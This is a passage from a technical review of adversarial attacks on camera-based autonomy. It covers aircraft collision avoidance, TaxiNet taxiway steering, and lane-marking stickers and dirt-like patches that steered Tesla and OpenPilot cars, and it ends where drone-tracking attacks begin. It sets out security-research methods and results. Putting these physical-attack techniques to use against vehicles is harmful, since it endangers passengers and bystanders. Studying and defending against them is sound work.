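Corso and colleagues left false detections out of the risk function, reasoning that they reduce efficiency but do not affect collision risk. That holds for an encounter between two aircraft in otherwise empty airspace. But in busy airspace or close to the ground, a false detection could cause an aircraft to maneuver toward a real hazard.

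### A system tested in flight

*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) put AirTrack on a six-rotor drone and used its detections to change the drone's course. The 1.6 kg payload carries six cameras and does all its computing on board. It combines detections from different cameras into one track and passes that track to a safety controller. The controller uses a control barrier function, whose value depends on the distance and closing speed between the aircraft and is negative while they are safely apart. At each step, the controller finds the smallest change to the planned speed and turn that should keep this value from becoming positive.

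The team estimated that AirTrack needs an intruder to span about 14 pixels for reliable tracking. Their multirotor intruder reaches that size at 287 m and their larger fixed-wing intruder at 525 m. At the closing speeds in the head-on tests, this leaves a total of 14 seconds to track and avoid the multirotor and 13 seconds for the fixed-wing aircraft.

In simulation, all 12,000 encounters would have breached the separation limit without avoidance. With ViSafe, 605 of the 6,000 encounters with an intruder above the horizon still breached it, as did 5,466 of the 6,000 with an intruder below the horizon. In flight tests, ViSafe failed to keep its distance in 4 of 17 encounters, all with the intruder below the horizon. In the three encounter types that the team flew with the intruder both above and below the horizon, ViSafe succeeded in all six attempts above and two of six below. Six successes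 are not strong evidence of reliability, because a system that failed a third of the time would still have about a 9% chance of producing them.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a background that changes too quickly for the system to establish a steady track. The training data may also contribute, since only 19% of the labeled aircraft in Amazon's collection are below the horizon. AirTrack's single-frame recall had already been lower there, at 36% compared with 59% above the horizon. A future attack study would need to report results above and below the horizon separately, because an attack can do little to worsen a system that already fails in nine out of ten encounters.

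The controller has a mathematical safety guarantee, but the team acknowledges that it holds only if perception is always accurate and never misses an intruder. The guarantee would therefore not apply if an attack on the detector succeeded. False detections also disturbed the controller, so the team had to filter the tracks to remove most of these errors.

### Why a distant intruder is an unusual target

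No published study appears to have tested a perturbation attack or an adversarial patch against a detector meant to find aircraft in flight for collision avoidance. The closest mention is in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022), which proposes as future work a patch for an aircraft's underside, trained only on images of that aircraft in the sky.

The small size of the target affects digital and physical attacks differently. An attacker who could alter the camera data could change millions of background pixels and would have only a faint speck to hide. Creating a false speck might be even easier, since the detector has to respond to very weak signals. In a system like AirTrack, however, the altered pixels would still need to have an effect after the system aligns successive frames, and they would need to produce detections that move consistently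 enough for the tracker to link them. A test on single images would not show whether an attack could do this.

The camera can barely resolve a physical patch on a distant intruder. If the intruder is 14 pixels across, a patch one-fifth as wide would span less than three pixels. Its fine detail would disappear, as it would on a distant runway, and the attack would amount to ordinary camouflage. For the patch to span 20 pixels, the intruder would have to span 100. ViSafe's fixed-wing intruder would reach that size at about 75 m, less than two seconds before a head-on collision at the speed tested.

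### Patches that hide parked aircraft

The most closely related evidence on attacks comes from images of aircraft photographed from above. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) wanted to hide parked military aircraft from software that scans drone footage. They optimized patches against YOLOv2, an earlier detector in the YOLO family, on 2,200 satellite and aerial images and tested them on another 850. During optimization they varied the patch's rotation, scale, noise and contrast, and penalized colors that a printer could not reproduce.

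A patch can also reduce detection by covering part of the aircraft, so the researchers compared each patch with random noise of the same size. A patch one-fifth as wide and high as the aircraft's bounding box reduced average precision to 5.6%, compared with 52.3% for noise. At one-tenth of the width and height, or 1% of the box's area, average precision was 37.8% with the patch and 94.0% with noise. The smaller patch gives clearer evidence that the pattern itself matters, because covering the same area with noise had little effect. The large patch was much less effective when placed beside the aircraft, where average precision was 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise. A less colorful patch was also less effective.

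All of these tests inserted the patches digitally. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but had not tried one on an aircraft. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) presents a physical method for hiding aircraft from overhead detectors. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) reports that its attack succeeded in scaled-down scenes without covering the target. Work on overhead detection has since included cars, such as Woo's tests of printed patches and *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defenses against patches on car roofs.

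These results do not apply to collision avoidance. From above, a parked aircraft shows its full outline at a fairly constant size, and a patch flat on its surface keeps nearly the same shape in the image. An approaching aircraft may show only its nose and the edges of its wings, and its image grows from a speck within seconds. The overhead detector also processes each image separately, whereas AirTrack compares successive frames and could still detect an intruder that no longer looks like an aircraft by its motion against the background.

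## Taxiway centerline tracking tested in simulators

Taxiing is well suited to closed-loop testing because the aircraft moves slowly over flat ground and can be steered using only two numbers, cross-track error and heading error. Much of the published work uses TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed for a project of DARPA, the American defense research agency.

### How TaxiNet steers an aircraft

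*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes the taxiing system, which uses a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The network estimates the cross-track and heading errors from each image, and a hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane, in which the aircraft taxis along a runway, so researchers use "runway" and "taxiway" almost interchangeably.

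Studies test different networks, and a weakness in one may not exist in another. One version from Boeing has 24 layers and takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels. Researchers at Stanford built a much smaller one that takes gray images of 8 by 16 pixels, because the programs that prove properties of networks cannot handle large ones.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering law for the small network as

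φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂,

where φ is the steering angle in degrees, p̂ the estimated cross-track error in meters and θ̂ the estimated heading error in degrees. If the network always places the aircraft 3 m to the right of its true position but estimates the heading correctly, the aircraft settles 3 m to the left of the centerline. This is twice the deviation Boeing allows. But it is well inside the edge of the simulated runway, 10 m from the centerline, which several TaxiNet studies use as their failure limit. A constant heading error of 5 degrees has almost the same effect, since 0.44 × 5 / 0.74 is about 3.

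The error also has to persist over several images. At the simulated speed of 5 m/s, with one image per second, the aircraft would take about six seconds to drift more than 1.5 m. If the 3 m error occurred in only one image, the aircraft would drift about 0.3 m before the controller brought it back.

### Disturbing every image

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer looked for a sequence of small image changes that would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. They first ran 400 ordinary simulations with four cloud conditions and times of day from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centerline and up to 20 degrees off its direction. After 20 seconds, it was 0.29 m from the line on average and never more than about 1 m away.

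An attacker who can alter all 128 pixels in every image has too many options to try one by one, so Julian and colleagues split the search into two parts. The first part finds the most harmful change to a single image, using Marabou, a program that proves properties of small neural networks. Marabou either finds a change within a per-pixel limit that raises the steering command by at least a given amount or proves that none exists. Projected gradient descent cannot provide such a proof. Repeating the Marabou query with different amounts narrows down the largest possible increase, and a similar search finds the largest decrease.

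The second part decides which way to push the steering at each step. In the simplest version, it chooses between the change that pushes the command as far as possible in one direction and the change that does the same in the other. A tree search starts with the aircraft near the centerline, tries different sequences in the simulator and runs more of its later trials on the sequences that look most promising. The score is higher for small disturbances, which the method assumes are more likely, and much lower for runs in which the aircraft stays on the taxiway. This combination, called adaptive stress testing, is designed to find the most likely way for the system to fail.

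With pixel values from 0 to 1, the search found no failure when each pixel could change by at most 0.027. At a limit of 0.028, or about seven levels on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, it found an attack that moved the aircraft more than 10 m from the centerline after 26 steps. At 0.040, the attack took 11 steps.

The order of the disturbances mattered at intermediate limits. At 0.040, a constant push of the steering to the left was enough to cause a failure. At 0.035, a constant push was too weak, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. With six options instead of two, it found a sequence that swung the aircraft back and forth across the centerline until it left the taxiway. Testing only a constant push would have missed these failures.

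Random noise was much less effective. At each step, the researchers tried 5,000 random disturbances, each limited to 0.035, and used the one that changed the steering most, but the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centerline. Ordinary camera noise is therefore unlikely to reproduce the attack.

The altered images suggested that the attack worked partly because the disturbances darkened the taxiway's edge lines until they were hard to make out. The aircraft also crossed the centerline in a gap between two dashes, where its steering was easier to disturb. To check this explanation, Julian and colleagues ran the same attack from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it did not. The attack therefore depends on timing as well as on the size of the disturbance.

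The threshold between 0.027 and 0.028 is not a safety margin, because it applies to one starting position and one pair of options, and a failed tree search does not prove that no harmful sequence exists. In addition, the failure limit was 10 m, so the aircraft could have broken Boeing's 1.5 m requirement at a much lower pixel limit. Julian and colleagues report only that the aircraft stayed within 5 m at 0.020.

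The assumed probabilities are also questionable. By the method's score, the 11-step failure at 0.040 was more likely than the 26-step failure at 0.028, because each added disturbance makes a sequence less likely. The calculation treats disturbances in successive images as independent, but a puddle or shadow would stay in view for several seconds.

This attack requires the network's parameters and a way to alter the reduced image inside the aircraft. Julian and colleagues reconstructed full-size taxiway images that would produce the disturbed ones, but many different scenes could give the same 128 values, and they did not test any of these images as a physical change to the pavement.

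*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) also creates misleading images for the taxiing task. The method selects images that worsen the resulting maneuver, so an image that changes the network's output without harming the steering would score poorly. It then adds the selected images to the training data.

### Why a safety proof can coexist with an attack

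Katz and colleagues proved that the small controller would keep the aircraft on the runway from a wide range of starting positions. The proof covers a different set of images from the attack, so the two results are consistent.

They trained an image generator on 10,000 simulated images from one 200 m stretch of runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's cross-track error, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation, such as which part of a centerline dash is visible. Connected, the generator and controller form a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which is much easier to analyze.

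The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the full range of steering angles that any generated image could cause, then used it to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this calculation showed that an aircraft starting on the runway and pointing within 10 degrees of the runway's direction would reach a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stay there. The result was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft pointed outward, probably because it had too little room to turn.

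The generator imitates clean runway images and does not produce the carefully chosen noise that Julian and colleagues used. Its training data also leaves out other weather and times of day. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could reproduce its training images, but left combining realistic variation with deliberate noise to future work.

Later studies have improved both parts of this method. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analyzed several control steps together, so less error built up between them. The older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. With a tighter set, researchers can prove safety in some cases that were previously inconclusive, but the proof still covers only generated images.

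Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built a more faithful image model with extra inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting. Their smallest taxiing model has 50,000 parameters and reproduced unseen simulator images better than the original generator, which has 2.76 million. For taxiing, they tested only image quality, and they applied their new proof method to a car's emergency braking. They acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that the image model matches a real camera.

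### Searching for failures without an attacker

Fremont and colleagues varied the test conditions instead of the pixels. They used their toolkit, VerifAI, for falsification, a search for conditions in which a system violates its specification. VerifAI varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain, then ran TaxiNet for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centerline, the researchers adapted Boeing's requirement so that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the line during the first 10 seconds and stay there.

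Boeing did not initially tell the university team which training images it had used, so the team could not aim its tests at known gaps. The published figures come from a second round of tests, for which the team trained its own version after learning how Boeing had trained the original.

In more than 4,000 random simulations, the aircraft met the adapted requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the researchers repeated the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always succeeded, so the network had caused the failures, not the controller.

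These results are not comparable with those from the 400 ordinary runs by Julian and colleagues, although they look much worse. Fremont and colleagues used a different network, more extreme starting positions, rain, a wider range of times of day and a much longer stretch of runway. They also required the aircraft to remain near the line, while Julian and colleagues reported its position after 20 seconds.

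Random testing can miss failures that occur from only a few starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead worked backward from the runway's edge. They calculated the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. For each starting state x, they computed

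V(x) = min l(x(τ)) over all times τ in the test,

where x(τ) is the aircraft's state after τ seconds and l is its distance from the edge, counted as negative once it is outside. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway.

This calculation needs the steering command in every state, but the command depends on the camera image, which no formula can predict. Chakraborty and Bansal placed a grid of about a million points over a 150 m stretch of runway, varying the cross-track error, distance along the runway and heading. They rendered one image at each point, recorded the steering command and used a numerical solver to calculate V. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating a complete run from every point would have taken 67.5 days.

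They also calculated the unsafe set for a network that estimates the position perfectly. Some starting states near the edge are unsafe even with perfect estimates, so only the additional unsafe states are due to the real network's errors. These were more common when the aircraft started to the right of the centerline. The camera is on the right wing, so it has a narrower view of the runway from that side.

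The result is an approximation because the solver estimates what happens between grid points. It also covers only the conditions in which the images were rendered, so a new time of day requires a new set of images. VerifAI, by contrast, can vary the time and weather along with the starting position.

### Shadows, darkness and painted markings

Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet performed poorly in the dim light of early morning and, more surprisingly, on clear afternoons. The aircraft's own shadow entered the camera's view shortly after noon and moved across it as the day went on. Clouds made the shadow fainter, so cloudy afternoons could be easier than clear ones. To test whether the shadow was the cause, the researchers turned off shadows in X-Plane and repeated the runs, and the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

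In tests by Chakraborty and Bansal, darkness sometimes helped the aircraft taxi and sometimes hindered it. At one location, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because the centerline was too dim. At another, it left the runway in the morning because the network mistook a marking near the side of the runway for the centerline. At night this marking was barely visible, and the aircraft taxied successfully.

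Chakraborty and Bansal confirmed the cause by covering the marking with a patch in the runway's color. The aircraft then completed the morning run. When they gradually brightened only the marking in a night image, the error in the estimated position grew. Finding one case of this failure through random simulations took an average of 145 attempts.

Fremont and colleagues also found that the aircraft often veered off completely where a second runway crossed the test runway and interrupted its centerline and edge markings. They varied the position and appearance of a simulated tire mark, but it had a negligible effect, so they removed it from the main tests.

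The tire-mark result shows that not every unusual mark on the pavement will mislead the network. It is weak evidence that a deliberate attack would fail, because Fremont and colleagues published no figures for it and did not describe optimizing the mark to deceive the network. A tire mark is also different from a painted line that resembles the centerline. The side marking is closer to the lane stickers researchers have used to mislead cars, although it was already part of the simulated runway.

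### Retraining on new conditions

Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on images from a wider range of conditions, keeping the training set the same size. They also tried sampling the conditions more evenly, and concentrating samples on the start of the runway and the area around the crossing, where performance was worst.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
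|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of difficult locations | 86% | 0.5% |

The randomly sampled and evenly sampled training sets produced almost the same success rate but very different rates of leaving the runway. Retraining also removed the dependence on time of day and clouds.

After retraining with extra images of the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed several meters from the centerline. Elsewhere, it performed worse than with the other two retrained networks.

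Adding failures to the training data does not always help. In another experiment, the researchers continued training the network in the second row on 20% more images. Using general images raised its success rate from 82% to 85%, but using only images of the crossing reduced it to 73%. Even the best network failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system. They also stress that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

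### Estimating the probability of failure

Finding a failure does not show how likely it is. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) estimated the probability that errors in individual images would accumulate and cause a failure. They used Boeing's larger network and 11,108 images from their industry partner, and assumed the images were representative.

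Their method replaces the camera and network with a table of errors. The researchers divided cross-track error into five bands, one in the center and two on each side, and heading error into three. They then counted how often the network assigned images from each band to the correct band or to another one. For example, it correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, so this outcome has a probability of 67.5% in the model. A program called PRISM combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the chance that the aircraft would go more than 8 m from the centerline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

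The network placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the centerline in only eight images. Much more often, it placed the aircraft in the center when the aircraft was off to one side. It made this error in about 44% of the off-center images. The error is dangerous mainly if it persists, because the aircraft may then never return to the centerline.

The average errors were large, about 1.2 m in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. Under the steering law given earlier, a constant heading error of 7.9 degrees would leave the aircraft about 4.7 m from the centerline. The actual errors vary in size and direction, so this is not a prediction, but it shows how a persistent error can take the aircraft off the centerline.

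PRISM's model draws a new error at every step using the same probabilities, even though successive images usually show the same shadow or marking. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis assumes an unchanging distribution of images, which an attack would violate. The probabilities for normal operation are therefore of little use for estimating the risk under attack. They could be recalculated from attacked images, but the model would also have to account for errors that persist from one image to the next.

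The same problem affects the study's runtime monitor, which checks the network during operation and can reject its output if it finds internal patterns associated with large errors. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy in classifying heading rose from 70% overall to 76% on the accepted ones. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If the rejections were independent, it would abort about three times in 100 million attempts. But if a shadow caused the first rejection, it would probably still be there in the next image, so the true abort rate could be much higher.

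Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images. This took so much computation that they could cover only four steps within their two-hour limit, and they excluded errors that had not occurred in the data. The intervals therefore do not show how likely the aircraft is to stay safe over a full taxi route.

### Deliberate attacks and ordinary failures

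The methods answer different questions, and their failure limits vary widely:

| Study | What it varies | Failure limit | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues | Every pixel, within a small limit | 10 m | That a harmful sequence exists |
| Katz and colleagues | Position, heading and generated images | 10 m | That no generated image causes failure from certain starts |
| Fremont and colleagues | Weather, time and starting position | 1.5 m after 10 seconds | How often failures occur in the chosen conditions |
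| Chakraborty and Bansal | Starting position, in morning and night scenes | 10 m | Which starting positions lead off the runway |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Errors drawn at measured rates | 8 m or 35 degrees | How likely failure is if those rates hold |

Of these five studies, only the one by Julian and colleagues simulated a deliberate attack, and the failures it found required coordinated changes to successive images. Fremont and colleagues argue that failures caused by weather or shadows are more meaningful because they could easily occur in the real world. This is a good argument when the concern is ordinary safety, since a system that fails on sunny afternoons needs fixing whether or not anyone would attack it.

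The distinction is less clear for security. An attacker doesn't need to control the camera data if changing the pavement produces the same error, and could also wait for conditions in which the network already performs badly. The misleading side marking shows that paint alone can cause the simulated aircraft to leave the runway. But Chakraborty and Bansal found this marking by analyzing an existing scene, and neither they nor Fremont and colleagues searched for a new marking with the same effect. Such a marking would have to mislead the network for several seconds as the aircraft approached, and would have to work with a real camera as well as X-Plane's rendering.

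## Lane-marking attacks tested on cars

Car tests have shown that a marking on real pavement, seen by a real camera, can change where a moving vehicle goes. The TaxiNet studies did not show this. The attacks usually target automated lane centering, in which a network finds the lane lines in the camera image and a controller plans a path midway between them and steers along it. The driver has to be ready to take over at any moment.

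### Stickers that created a false lane

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes two kinds of lane test on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The lab first tried to hide a real line. Strong noise added to digital images erased the line from the lane-detection network's output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches on real pavement also removed a line from the car's display, but the lab judged that a driver would easily notice them. It concluded that the lane detection was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

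A network that can complete a broken line may also detect a line where there is none. To test this, the lab put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the real lane lines stop. With automatic steering on, the car followed the stickers as if they continued a lane line and entered the oncoming lane. The lab doesn't report the number of runs or a success rate, so the test shows the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

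The same researchers also broke into the car's Autopilot computer through software flaws and steered the car with a gamepad. That attack bypasses the camera, and the sticker attack works without the software intrusion. In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla said it had fixed the main software flaw in updates in 2017 and 2018. It called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had apparently patched the bugs, but Tesla claimed a fix only for the software intrusion.

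In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) searched systematically for false markings, using the same car model and software version. Their attack was black-box, but they had reverse-engineered the firmware, so they could feed altered images to the lane detector and read its output. They automatically varied the marking's shape, position and brightness, looking for markings that were hard for a person to see but produced a clear false lane. The search worked best on uncluttered ground. None of the five starting images had a detectable lane line on the side where the researchers added a marking.

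Jing and colleagues then put stickers on real pavement and drove toward them. The detector reported a false lane in both bright and dark surroundings, though less strongly when the stickers were at an angle to the road. At a crossroads, the car swerved 5.1 m and continued in the oncoming lane at just over 40 km/h, with no human input. They do not say how many times they tried this.

The researchers argue that a driver could not react in time, because the swerve would take 0.918 seconds and drivers need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to respond to something unexpected. However, they calculated the 0.918 seconds from the car's speed and did not measure it. To move 5.1 m sideways in that time, a car that starts out driving straight would have to accelerate sideways at about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tires can usually provide. At 3 m/s², which is a firm turn, the swerve would take about 1.8 seconds.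 An attentive driver might therefore have time to react, though perhaps not enough to stay out of the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behavior, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

### Patches that look like road dirt

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) addresses the harder case of a road with intact lane lines. It targets OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many car models. The attack is white-box and assumes the attacker has recorded a drive along the target road. It succeeds if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the researchers take as a driver's average reaction time. Leaving the lane means deviating by 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a narrower local road.

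OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering can turn, so at 72 km/h a single misleading image can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm before the next one arrives. The attack therefore has to work on many images in a row, and each success changes the images that follow. If the patch pulls the car to the left, the next image shows the road from farther left and at a different angle. A pattern optimized only for the car's original path would soon appear in views it was not designed for.

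Sato and colleagues therefore simulate the car's motion while they optimize the patch. Let sₜ be the car's position, heading and speed at image t, and τₜ the steering angle that the lane-centering system chooses. A simple motion model M gives the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, τₜ).

The researchers insert the pattern into a recorded image, run the lane-centering system to get τₜ, and calculate the next state. They then shift and rotate the next recorded image to show what the camera would see from there. At the end of the drive, they adjust the pattern to bend the planned path further and repeat the process. The search can take thousands of rounds, so using a real car or a full simulator for each one would be far too slow.

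They tested the method on 40 ten-second recordings, attacking once to the left and once to the right in each. It succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of the 80 cases, depending on how visible they allowed the patch to be, and took about 0.9 seconds on average. They compared it with expectation over transformation applied to single images, which accounts for different viewpoints but not for how the attack changes them. With the longest patches, expectation over transformation succeeded in 50% of cases and the method with the motion model in 100%. With patches a third as long, the rates were 0% and 66%.

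Drawing extra white lines was also much less effective, succeeding in 54% of cases over the longer area and 2.5% over the shorter one. The small stickers in the Tesla tests may therefore have worked only because no real lane lines were nearby.

These results all come from digital patches in recorded images. For a physical test, the researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed OpenPilot's camera in front of them. OpenPilot output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The effect persisted under all 12 light levels tested, but the brightest was similar to an overcast midday, and direct sunlight is dozens of times brighter than that.

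In a test with a Toyota Camry at 45 km/h, Sato and colleagues injected errors from a simulated attack into the lane detector's output. No real car drove over a printed patch. The Camry hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same detector. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic braking never engaged. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota's braking system intervenes only when a collision is almost certain. Cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so the car might have responded differently to a truck.

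### Why detection accuracy can mislead

The standard accuracy score for lane detectors is the share of sampled points on the lane lines that the network places within 20 pixels of their true position. It gives a distant point the same weight as one just ahead of the car, although nearby points matter more for steering. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, instead measured how far the car strays. Their score is

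max |Lₜ − Cₜ| over one second,

where Lₜ is the car's sideways position and Cₜ the position of the lane center. They simulated the car's motion in 100 recorded scenarios, with and without dirt-like patches, using four lane detectors:

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Deviation, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Deviation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
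| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

SCNN was the most accurate detector under attack, but it let the car stray 0.10 m farther than PolyLaneNet did. After further training on images like those in the test, SCNN had both the highest accuracy and the smallest deviation. Comparing scenarios for the same detector gives firmer evidence that accuracy is a poor predictor of how far the car will stray. The correlation between accuracy and deviation ranged from −0.27 to 0.08 under attack and stayed close to zero after the extra training.

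A useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with deviation, since better detection should keep the car closer to the center. Yet Sato and Chen also count the score's strong negative correlation in normal driving, between −0.57 and −0.65, as a fault.

### Whether the results hold for newer systems

The Tesla tests used software from 2018, and the main dirty-patch results are for an OpenPilot network from December 2019. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) covers a much later version of OpenPilot, tested in a driving simulator with the addition of simulated drivers, emergency braking and checks on unsafe commands. Steering attacks remained hard to counter, though highly alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents.

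They injected errors of the size reported in earlier studies rather than testing whether a patch could still fool the newer network, and they acknowledge that only some patches cause errors that lead to unsafe driving. Their finding that OpenPilot is highly vulnerable therefore applies only if a patch works. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives a reason for caution about assuming that one will, citing attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection in one component but did not change the behavior of a complete driving system.

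Other recent studies use different kinds of attack. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) assumes that the attacker can tamper with the training data so that an ordinary traffic cone later triggers an error. The attack worked on 57 of 100 photographs from four closed roads, a lower rate than in simulation. The target was a deliberately corrupted research version of LaneATT, so the result is not evidence about a commercial network with clean training data. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses roadside objects to attack the maps that some cars build as they drive. Neither study shows whether a pavement marking would still mislead a current production car.

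### What carries over to taxiways

The car tests establish that a flat marking can create a line in a real network's output, and that a vehicle can follow it. Both Tesla swerves happened at junctions where the real lines stopped, and TaxiNet also failed where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. On an unbroken taxiway, a false line would appear alongside a real one, a situation in which short added lines rarely worked on roads. None of the taxiing studies described above tested an optimized marking on real pavement, and the conditions differ in several ways:

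| | Roads | Taxiways |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 40 km/h to highway speed | 18 km/h in TaxiNet tests, often faster for airliners on straights |
| Camera height | A little over 1 m | Several meters on a large aircraft |
| Lines | White or yellow, typically 10 cm wide, on both sides | One yellow centerline, at least 15 cm wide |
| Access | Open to the public | Fenced and controlled |
| Inspection | Irregular | Normally at least daily |
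| Route | Drivers choose their lane and position | Aircraft follow the same marked lines |
| Supervision | One driver | Usually two pilots |

Lower speed gives a pilot more time to react. A car that strays 0.735 m in 0.9 seconds at 72 km/h travels 18 m in that time. An aircraft following the same curve at TaxiNet's 5 m/s would take 3.6 seconds. If it kept turning at the same rate, it would reach the 10 m failure limit common in the TaxiNet studies after about 66 m and 13 seconds. This estimate ignores the differences between steering a car and an airliner, but it suggests that a marking would have to mislead the network over a much longer distance than on a road.

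A higher camera could help an attacker because the image would keep more of the pattern's detail. At a distance of 20 m, a marking 1 m long spans about 0.16 degrees vertically for a camera 1.2 m above the ground, and about 0.64 degrees for one 5 m above it. However, the higher camera would also see the real centerline more clearly. A pattern designed for white road lines and a low camera is unlikely to transfer unchanged to aircraft.

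The attacker's knowledge is the part of the car attacks that applies least to aircraft. Anyone can buy a car, examine its software and record a public road, but few people can obtain an aircraft maker's network or film from a taxiway. Without the network, an attacker would need patches designed on another network to work on the aircraft's as well. The patches made by Sato and colleagues transferred between three versions of OpenPilot's lane detector 63% of the time on average, which is weak evidence about a different manufacturer's network. Fixed taxi routes make the camera's path easier to predict, but this may help an attacker less than it seems, because the road patches still succeeded at least 95% of the time when the car's position differed from the planned one by an average of 1 m.

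Inspection would probably work better against dirt-like patches, which covered tens of meters of road, than against a few small stickers. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over driving if they saw the less visible patches, but ordinary drivers' answers are weak evidence of what trained airport staff would notice. Tesla's argument that the driver can intervene is stronger for two pilots at taxi speed than for one driver on a highway, but it would not apply to an aircraft that taxied without anyone watching.

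## Physical attacks tested on drones that track or steer by camera

A drone that follows a person brings its camera to that person, who may be the attacker, whereas in the car tests the attacker had to mark the road and wait for the right car. Anyone can buy a drone of this kind, so researchers have been able to test printed patterns against complete products in flight.

### How a following drone keeps its distance

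The operator selects the person to follow. The tracker, a neural network, stores this first view as a template and looks for the best match in each new frame. It outputs a box around the match and a confidence score. A controller turns the drone to keep the box in the middle of the image, and moves the drone forward or back to keep the box the same size. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, call keeping the box the same size the most widely adopted way to control a following drone's distance.

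The method infers distance from the size of the tracker's box instead of measuring it directly. It treats a smaller box as a sign of greater distance, much like an estimate based on a runway's width. If the tracker locks onto something smaller than the person, the box also shrinks, and the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size.

Suppose a drone is following someone at 12 m, and the person hides behind an umbrella that looks as tall as they did. If the tracker draws its box around a part of the umbrella half as tall, the drone will come to 6 m. In general, it stops at

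d = λ · r · d₀,

where d₀ is the starting distance, λ the umbrella's height relative to the person's, and r the box's height relative to the umbrella's. Pulling the drone from 12 m to 0.5 m would require a box only about 4% as tall as the umbrella.

Xie and colleagues define r as a ratio of areas, but their derivation treats it as a ratio of lengths. They write that a box with half the umbrella's area would halve the following distance. The sides of that box would be about 71% as long as the umbrella's, so the distance would fall only to about 71% of its original value.

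### Earlier attacks on the image data

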